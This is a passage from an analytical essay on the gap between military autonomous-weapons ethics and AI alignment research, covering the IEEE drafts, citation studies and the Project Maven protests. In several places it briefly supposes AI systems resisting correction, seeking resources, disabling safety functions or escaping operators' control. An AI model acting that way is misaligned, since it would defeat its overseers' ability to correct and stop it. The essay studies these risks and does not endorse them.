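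The comparison is weak because soldiers can fill the gaps in an order. A sergeant who finds medics beside the vehicle knows that whoever ordered the vehicle destroyed did not have them in mind. The sergeant can hold fire and radio back, and may face a court-martial for failing to. The drone can do neither unless someone foresaw the case and wrote it into the software. An order to a machine therefore has to anticipate nearly everything that matters, and Krakovna and colleagues' cases of specification gaming suggest that this is hard even in a task involving a robot arm and two Lego blocks. Devitt's directive could instruct the drone to break off whenever it is uncertain, but in the farmyard the match was excellent, so that instruction would not have applied. The medical comparison is also weak on consent, since a patient's directive governs the patient's own treatment, and the medics had not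 consented to anything.

### Two chapters in one draft

Most of this debate took place in philosophy journals and at the United Nations, where alignment researchers had little reason to look. But in 2016 people from both communities wrote parts of the same document.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional body that writes technical standards and has more than 400,000 members. In December 2016 it published a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment. More than a hundred people contributed to the draft, and a separate committee wrote each of its eight chapters. One chapter covered the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and another covered autonomous weapons.

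| | General AI and superintelligence | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Malo Bourgon, Richard Mallah | Richard Mallah |
| Other members | Paul Christiano, Carrick Flynn, Bart Selman, Roman Yampolskiy | Peter Asaro, Ryan Gariepy, Eric Horvitz, Heather Roff, Stuart Russell, Bernhard Schölkopf, Noel Sharkey, Catherine Tessier |
| Endnotes | 30, to 23 different works | 2 |
| Works cited from the other field | None | None |

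Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded, and Flynn worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Their committee's chapter summarizes the alignment agenda as of 2016. The committee cited Amodei and colleagues, Bostrom and Yudkowsky on how a badly specified objective leads to bad behavior. It cited Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro for the argument that capable systems tend to seek resources and protect themselves unless their objective discourages it. It also recommended that AI systems be corrigible as Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) defined the term, which includes helping operators shut them down, or at least not resisting.

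The committee based its warning about adding safety late on an example from ordinary software. The designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This saved memory but left programs open to a kind of attack that was still among the most common and damaging decades later. The committee wanted AI developers to think about safety before making choices like that. It also wanted systems to be "safe by design", with boxes, tripwires and monitors as backups. A system would not meet that standard if it had strong incentives to manipulate its operators and was merely unable to do so.

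Sharkey, Asaro and their colleagues on the weapons committee were closer to the arms-control debate. They listed eleven issues, from the definition of autonomy to the danger of weapons that nobody can trace to an owner. They were good on details that the phrase "in the loop" leaves out. Suppose a weapon requests an operator's permission to fire. An answer within a second is probably fine. If the answer takes several minutes, the situation may have changed. Either the operator must then study it again under pressure, or the weapon must determine whether the change matters. It is also unclear whether permission to attack a target ever expires.

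The weapons committee wanted a commander to be on the scene and to follow events in real time. The Army's drone would fail that test a few minutes after launch, and the committee conceded that some weapons already in service might fail it too. Systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome detect and intercept incoming missiles or shells within seconds, leaving an operator little to do except decide when to switch them off. But the committee was careless with the central terms. It listed "appropriate human judgment", "effective human control" and "meaningful human control" side by side, as if a designer who met one would meet them all.

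### What each committee cited

Both committees cited people they knew. A member of the general AI committee had written or co-written six of its 23 sources, and eight more had authors from the institutes where Bourgon and Flynn worked. Three of the rest are Wikipedia articles about software, and none of the 23 is about weapons.

The weapons chapter has only two endnotes, one to the Pentagon's 2012 directive and one to the Wikipedia article on the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Its reading lists add about 25 works. They include two articles by Sharkey, a statement against killer robots from Gariepy's company, and two documents from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey, Asaro and Sparrow helped found. They also include a 1978 study of how people control undersea robots, two reports from the Pentagon's Defense Science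 Board, and several philosophy books on the meaning of autonomy. The lists contain no alignment papers, but they do include the 2015 open letter, which Amodei and colleagues also cited.

Neither chapter refers to the other, even where their subjects overlap. The weapons committee warned that AI in competitive settings tends toward "goal-maximizing behavior" that could set off something like a flash crash between opposing forces. It cited only a Wikipedia article. About 25 pages earlier in the same draft, the general AI committee had cited several works on machines that pursue a goal too hard.

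The general AI committee, in turn, recommended that organizations set up boards of impartial experts to review projects on very capable AI. The boards would decide in advance which events should trigger a special review, such as a system improving itself quickly or resisting correction. Oddly, the committee modeled these boards on those in medicine and social science, even though the Pentagon had required senior officials to review autonomous weapons since 2012, under a directive cited in the weapons committee's endnotes.

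The two committees implicitly disagreed about how far to rely on people. The weapons committee wanted to require a well-informed human in the loop to deal with unpredictable weapons, while the general AI committee wanted designs whose good results depend as little as possible on the operators' virtue. They could have learned from each other, because the weapons committee said little about a fully informed commander who means harm, and the general AI committee did not explain how anyone would hold an operator to account.

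Mallah chaired or co-chaired both committees, so a lack of contact doesn't explain the silence between the two groups. He directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the open letter, and his biography in the draft lists "meaningful control and deep value alignment" among his interests. Russell sat on the weapons committee, but only the general AI committee cited a paper he had co-written on robots that learn what people want by working with them.

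There were other contacts between the two fields. Missy Cummings, who later took part in the Carnegie Mellon session, served on the general principles committee with two researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who designed an "ethical governor" to keep armed robots within the law of war, co-chaired a new committee whose members included Sparrow, though the committee's subject was machines and emotion.

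This is partly because committees wrote the draft for engineers rather than scholars, and a reading list need not be complete. The weapons committee did acknowledge the other field once. It noted that no standards existed for verifying that an autonomous weapon meets legal and ethical requirements, and it wanted AI safety organizations to help write them.

### After 2016

IEEE received more than 200 pages of comments on the draft and released a second version for comment in 2017. Its summary of that version placed both subjects under "Future Technology Concerns", along with emotional machines and mixed reality. This was a strange place for weapons, since the 2016 committee had named several that were already in service. The summary's ethical requirements for weapons had become more practical. Operators should be trained, clearly identifiable, and able to predict what the autonomous functions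 will do. Having trained and identifiable operators would help with tracing, and predictability would help a soldier choose where to draw the box.

The summary also expressed more doubt about general AI. The heading now read "Alleged Artificial General Intelligence", and the phrase "according to some theories" qualified the warning that unintended behavior would become more dangerous as systems grew more capable.

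Neither chapter appeared in the first full edition, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* of 2019. According to the acknowledgements, IEEE could not include them "for timing reasons", but they might appear later, after passing review. The chapter on mixed reality was missing for the same reason, so IEEE was probably not just avoiding two controversial subjects. Still, of the four subjects under "Future Technology Concerns", only emotional machines had a chapter in 2019. By then Asaro chaired the weapons committee, while Bourgon and Mallah still ran the one on general AI, so the two committees no longer shared a chair.

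The 2019 edition therefore has eleven chapters, none of them devoted to either subject. A trace of the weapons debate remains in the summary of the law chapter, where IEEE asks governments and industry to identify decisions that nobody should ever delegate to a machine, but does not name killing as one of them.

By 2017 the project had led IEEE to start work on eleven standards, numbered P7000 to P7010, on subjects including transparency, bias, and the data that schools hold on children. IEEE published the standard on well-being in 2020 and the one on addressing ethical concerns during design in 2021. None of the eleven has weapons or general AI in its title. P7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, comes closest to both. Such a standard could apply to a loitering drone as well as to a factory robot, although the general AI committee had wanted fail-safes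 to be the second line of defense.

Work on weapons continued separately, under the IEEE Standards Association. In 2021, an independent group produced a document on the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons. A research group followed it with a white paper on human decisions in defense AI, from design through to use. Its framework is meant to help people identify the technical conditions for obeying the law and determine who is responsible at each stage. The framework turns tracing into a procedure, and following it might have revealed the problem in the farmyard case, in which no single person knew enough.

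IEEE SA's description of the paper's scope lists two earlier IEEE efforts as foundations, the 2021 document and *Ethically Aligned Design*. It dates the latter to 2019 but links to a file labeled as the second version, which is more useful here because it still covered weapons. The other contributions that the group drew on, from across the natural and social sciences, were "too numerous to list". The IEEE SA record for the working group shows no current or superseded standards and no project to write one, so the group has not produced the verification standards that Mallah's committee asked for in 2016.

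## What the citation record shows

No published study appears to have counted how often defense autonomy ethics and alignment research cite each other. The nearest evidence comes from two studies of a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. In those studies, AI safety includes most alignment research, along with work on making models robust and hard to misuse. AI ethics mainly means work on bias, fairness, privacy and accountability in civilian settings such as hiring and criminal justice, and weapons are at best a small part of it.

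### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, starting with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were general ones on machine learning or language processing, and three specialized in ethics, fairness or trustworthy machine learning. The researchers searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard those mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, so a paper with only safety terms scores 1 and one with only ethics terms scores 0. Anything in between counts as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

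Roytburg and Miller then built a network that links any two people who have written a paper together, leaving out those with only one paper. Overall, 83.1% of links join two people in the same field. The figure is 73.5% for links involving safety researchers and 68.2% for links involving ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields counts once in the total but lowers each field's own figure. These percentages imply that about 47% of links are within safety, 36% are within ethics and 17% are between the two. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about half the links would be between the two, so the separation is real, though one link in six is still a fair amount of contact.

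The arithmetic works if every author belongs to one field or the other, but Roytburg and Miller class 51% of the authors in their network as mixed. They apparently left them out or assigned each to a side. In either case, the 83.1% figure does not reflect the many researchers who have touched both subjects. An author can easily count as mixed, though, since "transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list.

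Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. In the abstract, and again in the version published in July 2026, they describe this as 5% of papers providing more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their table of results is about authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration would therefore exist even without a divide, because a few prolific people connect everyone else in the network.

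Distances within the network also suggest a less clear-cut divide than the paper's term "schism" implies. A chain of five steps or fewer connects 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

The study is even less informative about defense. None of the twelve conferences is a defense venue, and the language model had instructions to exclude papers that merely apply AI to another domain, which would remove many papers about drones or targeting. The search terms also divide the weapons debate between the two fields. "Meaningful human control" and "human-in-the-loop" are on the ethics list, while "autonomous systems", "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race" are on the safety list. A paper that matched only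 "meaningful human control" and "autonomous systems" would score one half and count as a mixture of AI ethics and AI safety, even if its author had read nothing from either field. None of the study's 58 references is about military autonomy.

Co-authorship is also a much stronger tie than citation. Two groups could read and cite each other for years without writing a paper together, so the 83.1% can't be converted into a citation rate. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy sign of influence.

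### Who mentions the other field

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh came closer to measuring citation in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between ethics and safety. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they added papers, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection.

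A language model then read each paper, in full where possible, and recorded whether it referred to the other field. It found no such reference in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both scales were classified as disengagement. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements, 59 tried to join the fields on a shared problem, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

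Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score alone doesn't show refusal. Someone writing about filtering noise out of sensor data may have no reason to discuss fairness. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their agreement with the model was only moderate (0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then the human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

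The more useful result for defense is which topics connect the two fields. About 31% of the papers that join the fields deal with moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the papers that join them deals with robustness against attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. The fields overlap on which values a machine should serve, but hardly ever on whether it works under pressure. Nobody has checked whether defense and alignment follow the same pattern, but if they did, their contact would be weakest in testing, where the Pentagon's requirements are most concrete.

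This study is also of little use for understanding research on weapons. Defense ethicists publish in journals such as the *Naval War College Review*, *Defence Studies* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, or in reports from arms-control institutes, and the ethics half of the collection includes none of these. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also note that the papers they collected may not reflect the debates on LessWrong and similar forums. The omissions affect both communities, and the data can't show which is larger.

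### Studies of the weapons literature

Researchers have also mapped writing about autonomous weapons, but to answer other questions. In *Reconstructing International Humanitarian Law for the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Yulian, Kustiawan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 621 publications from 2014 to 2025 in the Scopus database. They looked at which keywords authors use together and found five clusters, none of them about alignment. The largest combines AI, autonomous weapons and ethics. The others cover war and international law, humanitarian law, war crimes and accountability, and technical matters such as automation and weapons reviews.

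The search partly explains this absence. Yulian and colleagues combined words for autonomous weapons with words for international law and excluded purely technical robotics papers, so an alignment paper would have had to discuss the law of war to be included. The selection is also puzzling because the initial search produced 621 documents, and 621 remained after the removal of duplicates and two rounds of screening.

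Yulian and colleagues take the distance between the AI and war-crimes clusters on their map as empirical proof of a gap in accountability. In support, they cite a classic paper on co-citation, which measures how often later authors cite the same two works together. But their map shows which keywords appear together, and two subjects can have different keywords even if their authors often cite each other. They list co-citation analysis among their methods but present no results from it. The map is better evidence about vocabulary. It places "meaningful human control" among the emerging terms of 2023 to 2025, although campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013, so legal scholars seem to have taken about a decade to make it a standard keyword.

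Other studies cover the engineering side. *Bibliometric Analysis of Scientific Publications on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, based on the Web of Science database, found that almost all research on combat drones is technical and that few papers have authors from more than one country. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2024) examines what researchers in that area study, who they are, and which countries and organizations they work in. Drone engineers and lawyers who write about drones may therefore cite each other nearly as rarely as either group cites alignment researchers. A study that treated the defense literature as one block would miss any such gap.

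### How much cross-citation is normal

Even a reliable count would need something to compare it with, because researchers in most fields mainly cite work in their own field. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) measured this tendency in three branches of AI: language processing, computer vision and general machine learning. Its baseline assumes that authors pick references at random from all three, so if a quarter of the available papers were about vision, a quarter of a language paper's citations would go to vision. Researchers in each branch cited their own branch 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as the baseline predicts. Nearly all citation between branches was well below the baseline, and it was lowest between language and vision. Since even these branches, which share many methods, cite each other so little, some distance between weapons ethicists and alignment researchers is to be expected.

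Some groups that work on nearly the same task also rarely cite each other. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on reward models, which score a language model's output during training, with research on evaluation metrics, which score output to measure its quality. The study collected about 10,000 citations per year for each field and searched the cited papers for words typical of that field, such as "reward" and "policy" or "metric". Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers, and few were to papers on metrics. Reward models are a standard tool in alignment, so alignment researchers can overlook closely related fields as well as distant ones.

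The same method could work for defense and alignment if someone found suitable words. "Control", "autonomy" and "oversight" would be useless because both groups use them constantly. "Corrigibility" and "weapon" would work better, but they would miss many papers. Starting from lists of authors would probably be more reliable.

### Four reference lists

Without a large study, the remaining option is to read reference lists one at a time. The table gives the results for four documents.

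| Document | Field | References | To the other field | Subject of those references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Alignment | 170 | 1 | The open letter on autonomous weapons |
| van Diggelen and colleagues (2023) | Defense | 43 | 3 | Control of superintelligence, value alignment, moral models for machines |
| Hepworth and colleagues (2026) | Defense | 66 | 0 | None |
| Yulian and colleagues (2026) | Defense | 26 | 0 | None |

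The figures count each work once, even if it appears twice in a list. A work belongs to the other field if its main subject is that field's problem, or if its authors are known mainly for working on it, though some cases are arguable.

The most interesting list is in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, a chapter by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023). They work at TNO, a Dutch research organization, and drew partly on a project for the Dutch defense ministry. In their account, people have meaningful control if they make all the moral decisions. They can make some of these in advance, for instance by forbidding a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians.

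Van Diggelen and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to say that general AI would create control problems "of an unprecedented nature". In the next sentence they set the subject aside because nobody knows whether or when such systems will appear. The other two references come in a passage about machines that make moral decisions for themselves. One, about how such a machine would get its model of morality, is to a paper co-written by Roman Yampolskiy, a member of the 2016 IEEE committee on general AI. The other is to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that if a machine learned all its values from people through value alignment, its decisions might still be indirectly under human control. They add that this may be the only feasible way to exercise control in advance over very capable machines in complex situations.

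That is close to the basic argument for alignment research, though it appears in a chapter about soldiers and robots. Van Diggelen and colleagues did not pursue it. In their trial, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town with simulated robot dogs, searching for victims of an explosion. The designers gave the robots no moral reasoning, so that any moral dilemmas would become apparent. All three alignment references therefore concern possibilities that the chapter mentions but leaves out of its scope or its experiment. The references are about values and superintelligence, and none is about testing, which is similar to the pattern Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found between safety and ethics.

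*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites no alignment research, which is more surprising. Like Devitt's 2023 paper with the same main title, it proposes that officers command robots instead of controlling them. The robot would work out how to carry out its mission, even in situations nobody had programmed it for. Someone would have to express the commander's intent in a form the robot can use, and then find out whether the robot has understood it. The paper lists measuring a machine's understanding as an open research problem. Alignment researchers have worked on versions of both tasks for years.

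Two of its references are borderline: *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers whose authors included Michael Horowitz, later a Pentagon policy official, and a 2026 paper on how machines could understand harm. Even if both counted, they would make up 3% of the list. Hepworth and colleagues cite themselves far more often than they cite anyone near alignment, with at least one of the four listed as an author on 12 of the 66 works.

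Of the 26 works Yulian and colleagues cite, eight are about how to do bibliometrics and 18 are about autonomous weapons, military power and the law. Their article is about who is responsible when a learning system does something its commander could not have predicted. Research on why learning systems behave unpredictably would be relevant, but a legal argument can treat the unpredictability as given.

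The best candidate for a shared reference is the open letter of 2015, a petition that reports no research. Amodei et al. and van Diggelen et al. both cite it. It is hard to assign to a field, as some references are, because it is about weapons but came from AI researchers. The table is sorted by subject, so the letter counts as a defense source for Amodei et al. but not as an alignment source for van Diggelen et al.

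### How far four lists can go

These documents are not a random sample. They deal with central subjects in their fields, and their full reference lists are freely available. The alignment side is especially thin, with only one complete list, from 2016. *Foundational Challenges*, a 2024 research agenda, cites at least two works on autonomous weapons, which is some evidence of change since then. But the table includes no alignment paper from 2025 or 2026, so it can't show whether alignment researchers began to read more about defense once militaries were using their models.

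Even a random sample of this size would settle very little. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which had independent verification of its results. A result of zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 27.8%. For a random sample of *n* papers with no positive cases, the upper limit of this kind of 95% interval is roughly 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), so it would take about 73 papers with no positive cases to bring the limit down to 5%.

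One of the three defense documents cites alignment research. If the three had been drawn at random, the same method would put the share of all such documents that do so anywhere from 6% to 79%. Counting individual references (3 out of 135) doesn't solve the problem of the small sample, because one group of authors chose all three, probably for related reasons, so the references are not independent. The table shows that some recent defense papers on closely related problems cite no alignment research and that at least one does, but it can't establish how common either case is.

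Counts like these can also miss contact that shows up in an author's vocabulary. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025), who work for the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, propose five criteria for deciding whether a military AI system is ready for use. The first is "Alignment", meaning how well the system's behavior matches the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders have set. They recommend reward modeling as one way to assess this and credit recent progress in AI safety research, although they exclude general AI from their subject. Ideas from alignment research had evidently reached some people in defense by then.

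Differences in genre make the citation record harder to interpret. Lawyers cite statutes, cases and other lawyers because these give a legal argument its authority. Machine-learning researchers cite the methods and results they have built on. Comparing a law review article with a machine-learning paper therefore mixes differences between genres with differences between communities. It would be fairer to compare research papers on the same task, such as supervising a machine that works faster than a person can follow.

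Official policy is the extreme case. The Pentagon's 2012 directive cites only the department's own documents, so it leaves out both alignment research and the military's human-factors research. The lack of citations to Yudkowsky and Bostrom therefore doesn't show that the officials drafting it hadn't read them.

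## Three explanations of the gap

The two communities may cite each other so little because they study different problems, because separate institutions and mutual suspicion keep them apart, or because they describe the same problems in different words. Nobody seems to have written a full defense of any of these explanations. The best arguments for them come from people debating other questions, such as what the Pentagon should fund or which weapons to ban.

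### Different problems

In January 2017, JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, told the Pentagon that its autonomous weapons had almost nothing to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any task a person might. Its study, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguished AGI from ordinary AI, which performs specific tasks.

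In extracts that the Federation of American Scientists (2017) published, the scientists wrote that weapons with some autonomy were "in no sense a step–not even a small step" toward the kind of autonomy AGI would have, the ability to set independent goals. They thought the Pentagon might be confusing the public by calling its weapons autonomous, because "autonomy" can mean either freedom of will or, as in "automatic", following a complicated set of rules in response to sensor readings.

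The Army's imagined loitering drone is autonomous only in the sense of "automatic". It has a camera and a matching rule, but no hidden goal. It killed the medics in the farmyard because it could not detect them and because people had sent it there.

JASON found a serious engineering problem with military AI. The scientists complained that AI researchers had not systematically addressed reliability, maintainability or resistance to attack. They also doubted that anyone could validate neural networks with the usual methods for software, and called this a potential roadblock, especially for lethal systems. They recommended that the Pentagon support a new discipline of AI engineering and invest only modestly in AGI, so an official who followed their advice in 2017 would have read about testing rather than reading Bostrom.

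Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a similar distinction, with more hostility, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They write that safety engineers try to keep a system from harming anyone or anything around it in a particular use and place. Alignment concerns the system's intent, and they regard much of the talk about intent as speculation.

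Suppose the Army requires the drone to break off at the edge of its box. If that safety function is rated level 2 on the four-level scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, it may fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times the drone needs it. Testers would try to show that it fails no more often than that. An alignment researcher would be more interested in a far more capable drone that might learn to disable the function because the function gets in the way of hitting targets. The researcher could learn little about that drone from tests of the simple one, even if the simple one passed them all.

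Some people on alignment forums have also called weapons a separate problem. They think weapons are too minor to matter for general AI, whereas JASON thought general AI was too remote to be relevant to weapons. When one user proposed that the first step toward alignment was to stop building machines designed to kill, others replied that arming an AI would not decide whether humanity survives. Suppose an AI misuses the weapons it controls. If its operators can stop it, the result may be a terrible disaster, but humanity survives and can learn from it. If they can never stop it, the AI is capable enough to acquire weapons that nobody gave it.

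This argument leaves out an AI of middling ability. People might manage to shut down such a system if it controlled only a data center, but not if it also controlled ten thousand drones.

The Future of Life Institute has tried to persuade the same audience that weapons matter. In a podcast with Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn, an expert on drone swarms, it treated rules on weapons as a way to set norms for AI worldwide. On the forums, it argued that autonomous weapons are an early test for the safety of advanced AI. Countries may race to build both because they fear coming second, and secrecy makes both harder to govern. Both are dangerous at first because they work poorly and later because they are capable.

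Skeptics replied that a weapons treaty might be poor preparation for governing AGI. One gave at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science or profitable services, where rules about warfare would be unsuitable. The institute's side conceded that its case would be weaker if AGI developed slowly in the private sector. So far, events look closer to the skeptic's scenario, since companies built the leading general-purpose models and militaries adopted them afterward.

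Most of the institute's parallels are about governments rather than machines. A weapons treaty could be good practice for an AI treaty even if the two technologies had nothing in common, so the parallels give diplomats more reason than they give engineers to read the other field's work. But one of the institute's arguments is about machines. When autonomous weapons fight each other, each side wants its own to be predictable to its commanders and unpredictable to the enemy. Simple, fixed rules make the weapons easier for both to predict. Designers will therefore face pressure to let weapons improvise, and two improvising systems may react to each other in ways nobody foresaw, too fast for anyone to intervene. This control problem gets worse as the technology improves, as alignment researchers expect theirs to.

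JASON's distinction also depends on tying alignment to general AI, and some recent work rejects that tie. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) treats value alignment as a problem even for narrow systems, and control as a problem only with strong AI. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses a model from economics in which a "principal" delegates work to an "agent". In that model, an AI system can be misaligned whenever its objective is misspecified or it has different information from the people it works for.

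The farmyard strike meets both conditions. The drone's objective included the vehicle but not the people around it, and the soldier could not see what the drone detected when it dived. By this definition, the Army had an alignment problem even though its drone had no will of its own.

But this definition is so broad that it also covers a badly set thermostat. It shows that weapons and general AI have a problem with the same structure, but a method developed for one may not help with the other. If the drone's camera could not distinguish a stretcher from the ground, no technique for teaching a machine human values would have saved the medics.

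If the two communities study different problems, most of the apparent parallels should prove superficial, and remedies from one field should usually fail in the other. This explanation should also become weaker as military systems become more general. JASON expected little progress toward AGI, but it had looked only at unclassified basic research. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reports that the scientists received no briefings on the Pentagon's own development programs.

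More recently, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, forecasts AI that exceeds human cognitive ability within a decade or less. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony from the research organization RAND, argues that the US government should prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control. People who accept these views have much less reason than JASON had to leave AGI for others to study.

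### Separate institutions

Even if the problems overlap, the people working on them may never meet. Sharif Calfee, a US Navy captain, interviewed 160 people at 50 organizations about how the Navy could adopt AI faster. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy hosted a talk on his conclusions and summarized it in *Bridging Tech-Military AI Divides in an Era of Tech Ethics*. Calfee noted that the government sometimes keeps its research secret, which hurts academic careers. He also said the Pentagon's procurement system is designed for projects that take 91 months, while companies adopt AI technologies in six to nine months.

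Alignment researchers work even faster and depend on different funders. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is like three years elsewhere when you work at the frontier of AI. Federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment. Since January 2024, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on the transition to very powerful AI.

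David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers who feel no need to reach others in machine learning are unlikely to write for lawyers at arms-control meetings.

The arms-control meetings are hard to join as well. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who later founded a center for alignment research there, joined the debate over these weapons in 2013 and spoke at a UN meeting on them in 2015. Russell (2022) recalls that it took him years to learn arms-control diplomacy. He found that arguments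 based on merit played "at best a secondary role" and could even hurt one's cause, so an alignment researcher used to winning arguments on a forum would have had much to learn.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) says that AI researchers have been "largely isolated from military governance conversations". It attributes this to the early regulatory efforts, which defense officials led with little technical input from scientists. The claim is about AI researchers in general, of whom alignment researchers are a small part.

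### Project Maven and mutual suspicion

Many people in the two fields also distrust each other. In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret drone video. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, but The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* noted that its results could improve the targeting of drone strikes. More than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter by the time of that article, and the number later passed 4,000. The letter, reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), said "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy against ever building "warfare technology".

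Several employees resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract. Thousands of AI researchers then pledged not to build autonomous weapons, and students at Stanford and other leading universities wrote to Google's chief executive in protest, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Economics Sure, but Don’t Forget Ethics with Artificial Intelligence*. Google also stayed out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon computing contract. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports the company's explanation that it lacked some of the necessary security clearances and could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles.

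Calfee, by contrast, understood Maven as a project meant to reduce civilian casualties. He said some people in government resented being shunned by companies and universities, because the military had funded the early work in computer science and AI. In March 2019 the defense site War on the Rocks published *The Hypocrisy of the Techno-Moralists in the Coming Age of Autonomy* (Hoffman, 2019), whose title gives an idea of the mood.

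Employees had less leverage when Google signed a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. This time the opponents included an alignment researcher, Turner, who describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* trying and failing to stop the deal from inside the company.

Technologists suspect the military of militarism, while defense specialists and other critics suspect that technologists are confusing the subject with science fiction. Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* complains that technology leaders warn of apocalyptic scenarios while militaries are already turning AI into weapons. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left the company in October 2026 because of current military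 contracts, "not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". Such phrases make the two concerns sound opposed, though a person can have both.

People have also dismissed autonomous weapons as science fiction. In 2017 Russell presented *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny armed drones, at the UN talks in Geneva. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why the delegates were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year a Turkish manufacturer had revealed the Kargu, a small attack drone that a UN report later linked to autonomous attacks in Libya.

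The Maven protests cannot have created the gap, because the IEEE committees on weapons and general AI already cited none of each other's literature in 2016, two years before the protests. The protests may have made the gap harder to close by discouraging some people from working with the military and making others in defense less willing to listen. But most of the protesters were ordinary employees and students, and their letter was about war, the company's reputation and public trust, so their views are weak evidence of what alignment researchers thought.

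### People who crossed over

Russell is the best-known person to work in both fields. He studies AI and has worked on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty. In 2013 Human Rights Watch asked him to support a campaign against killer robots. Two years later he explained autonomy to diplomats in Geneva by comparing a weapon to a chess program. Programmers write the program, but it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and chooses for itself which pieces to take. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on camera images whose content the operator could not have known at launch.

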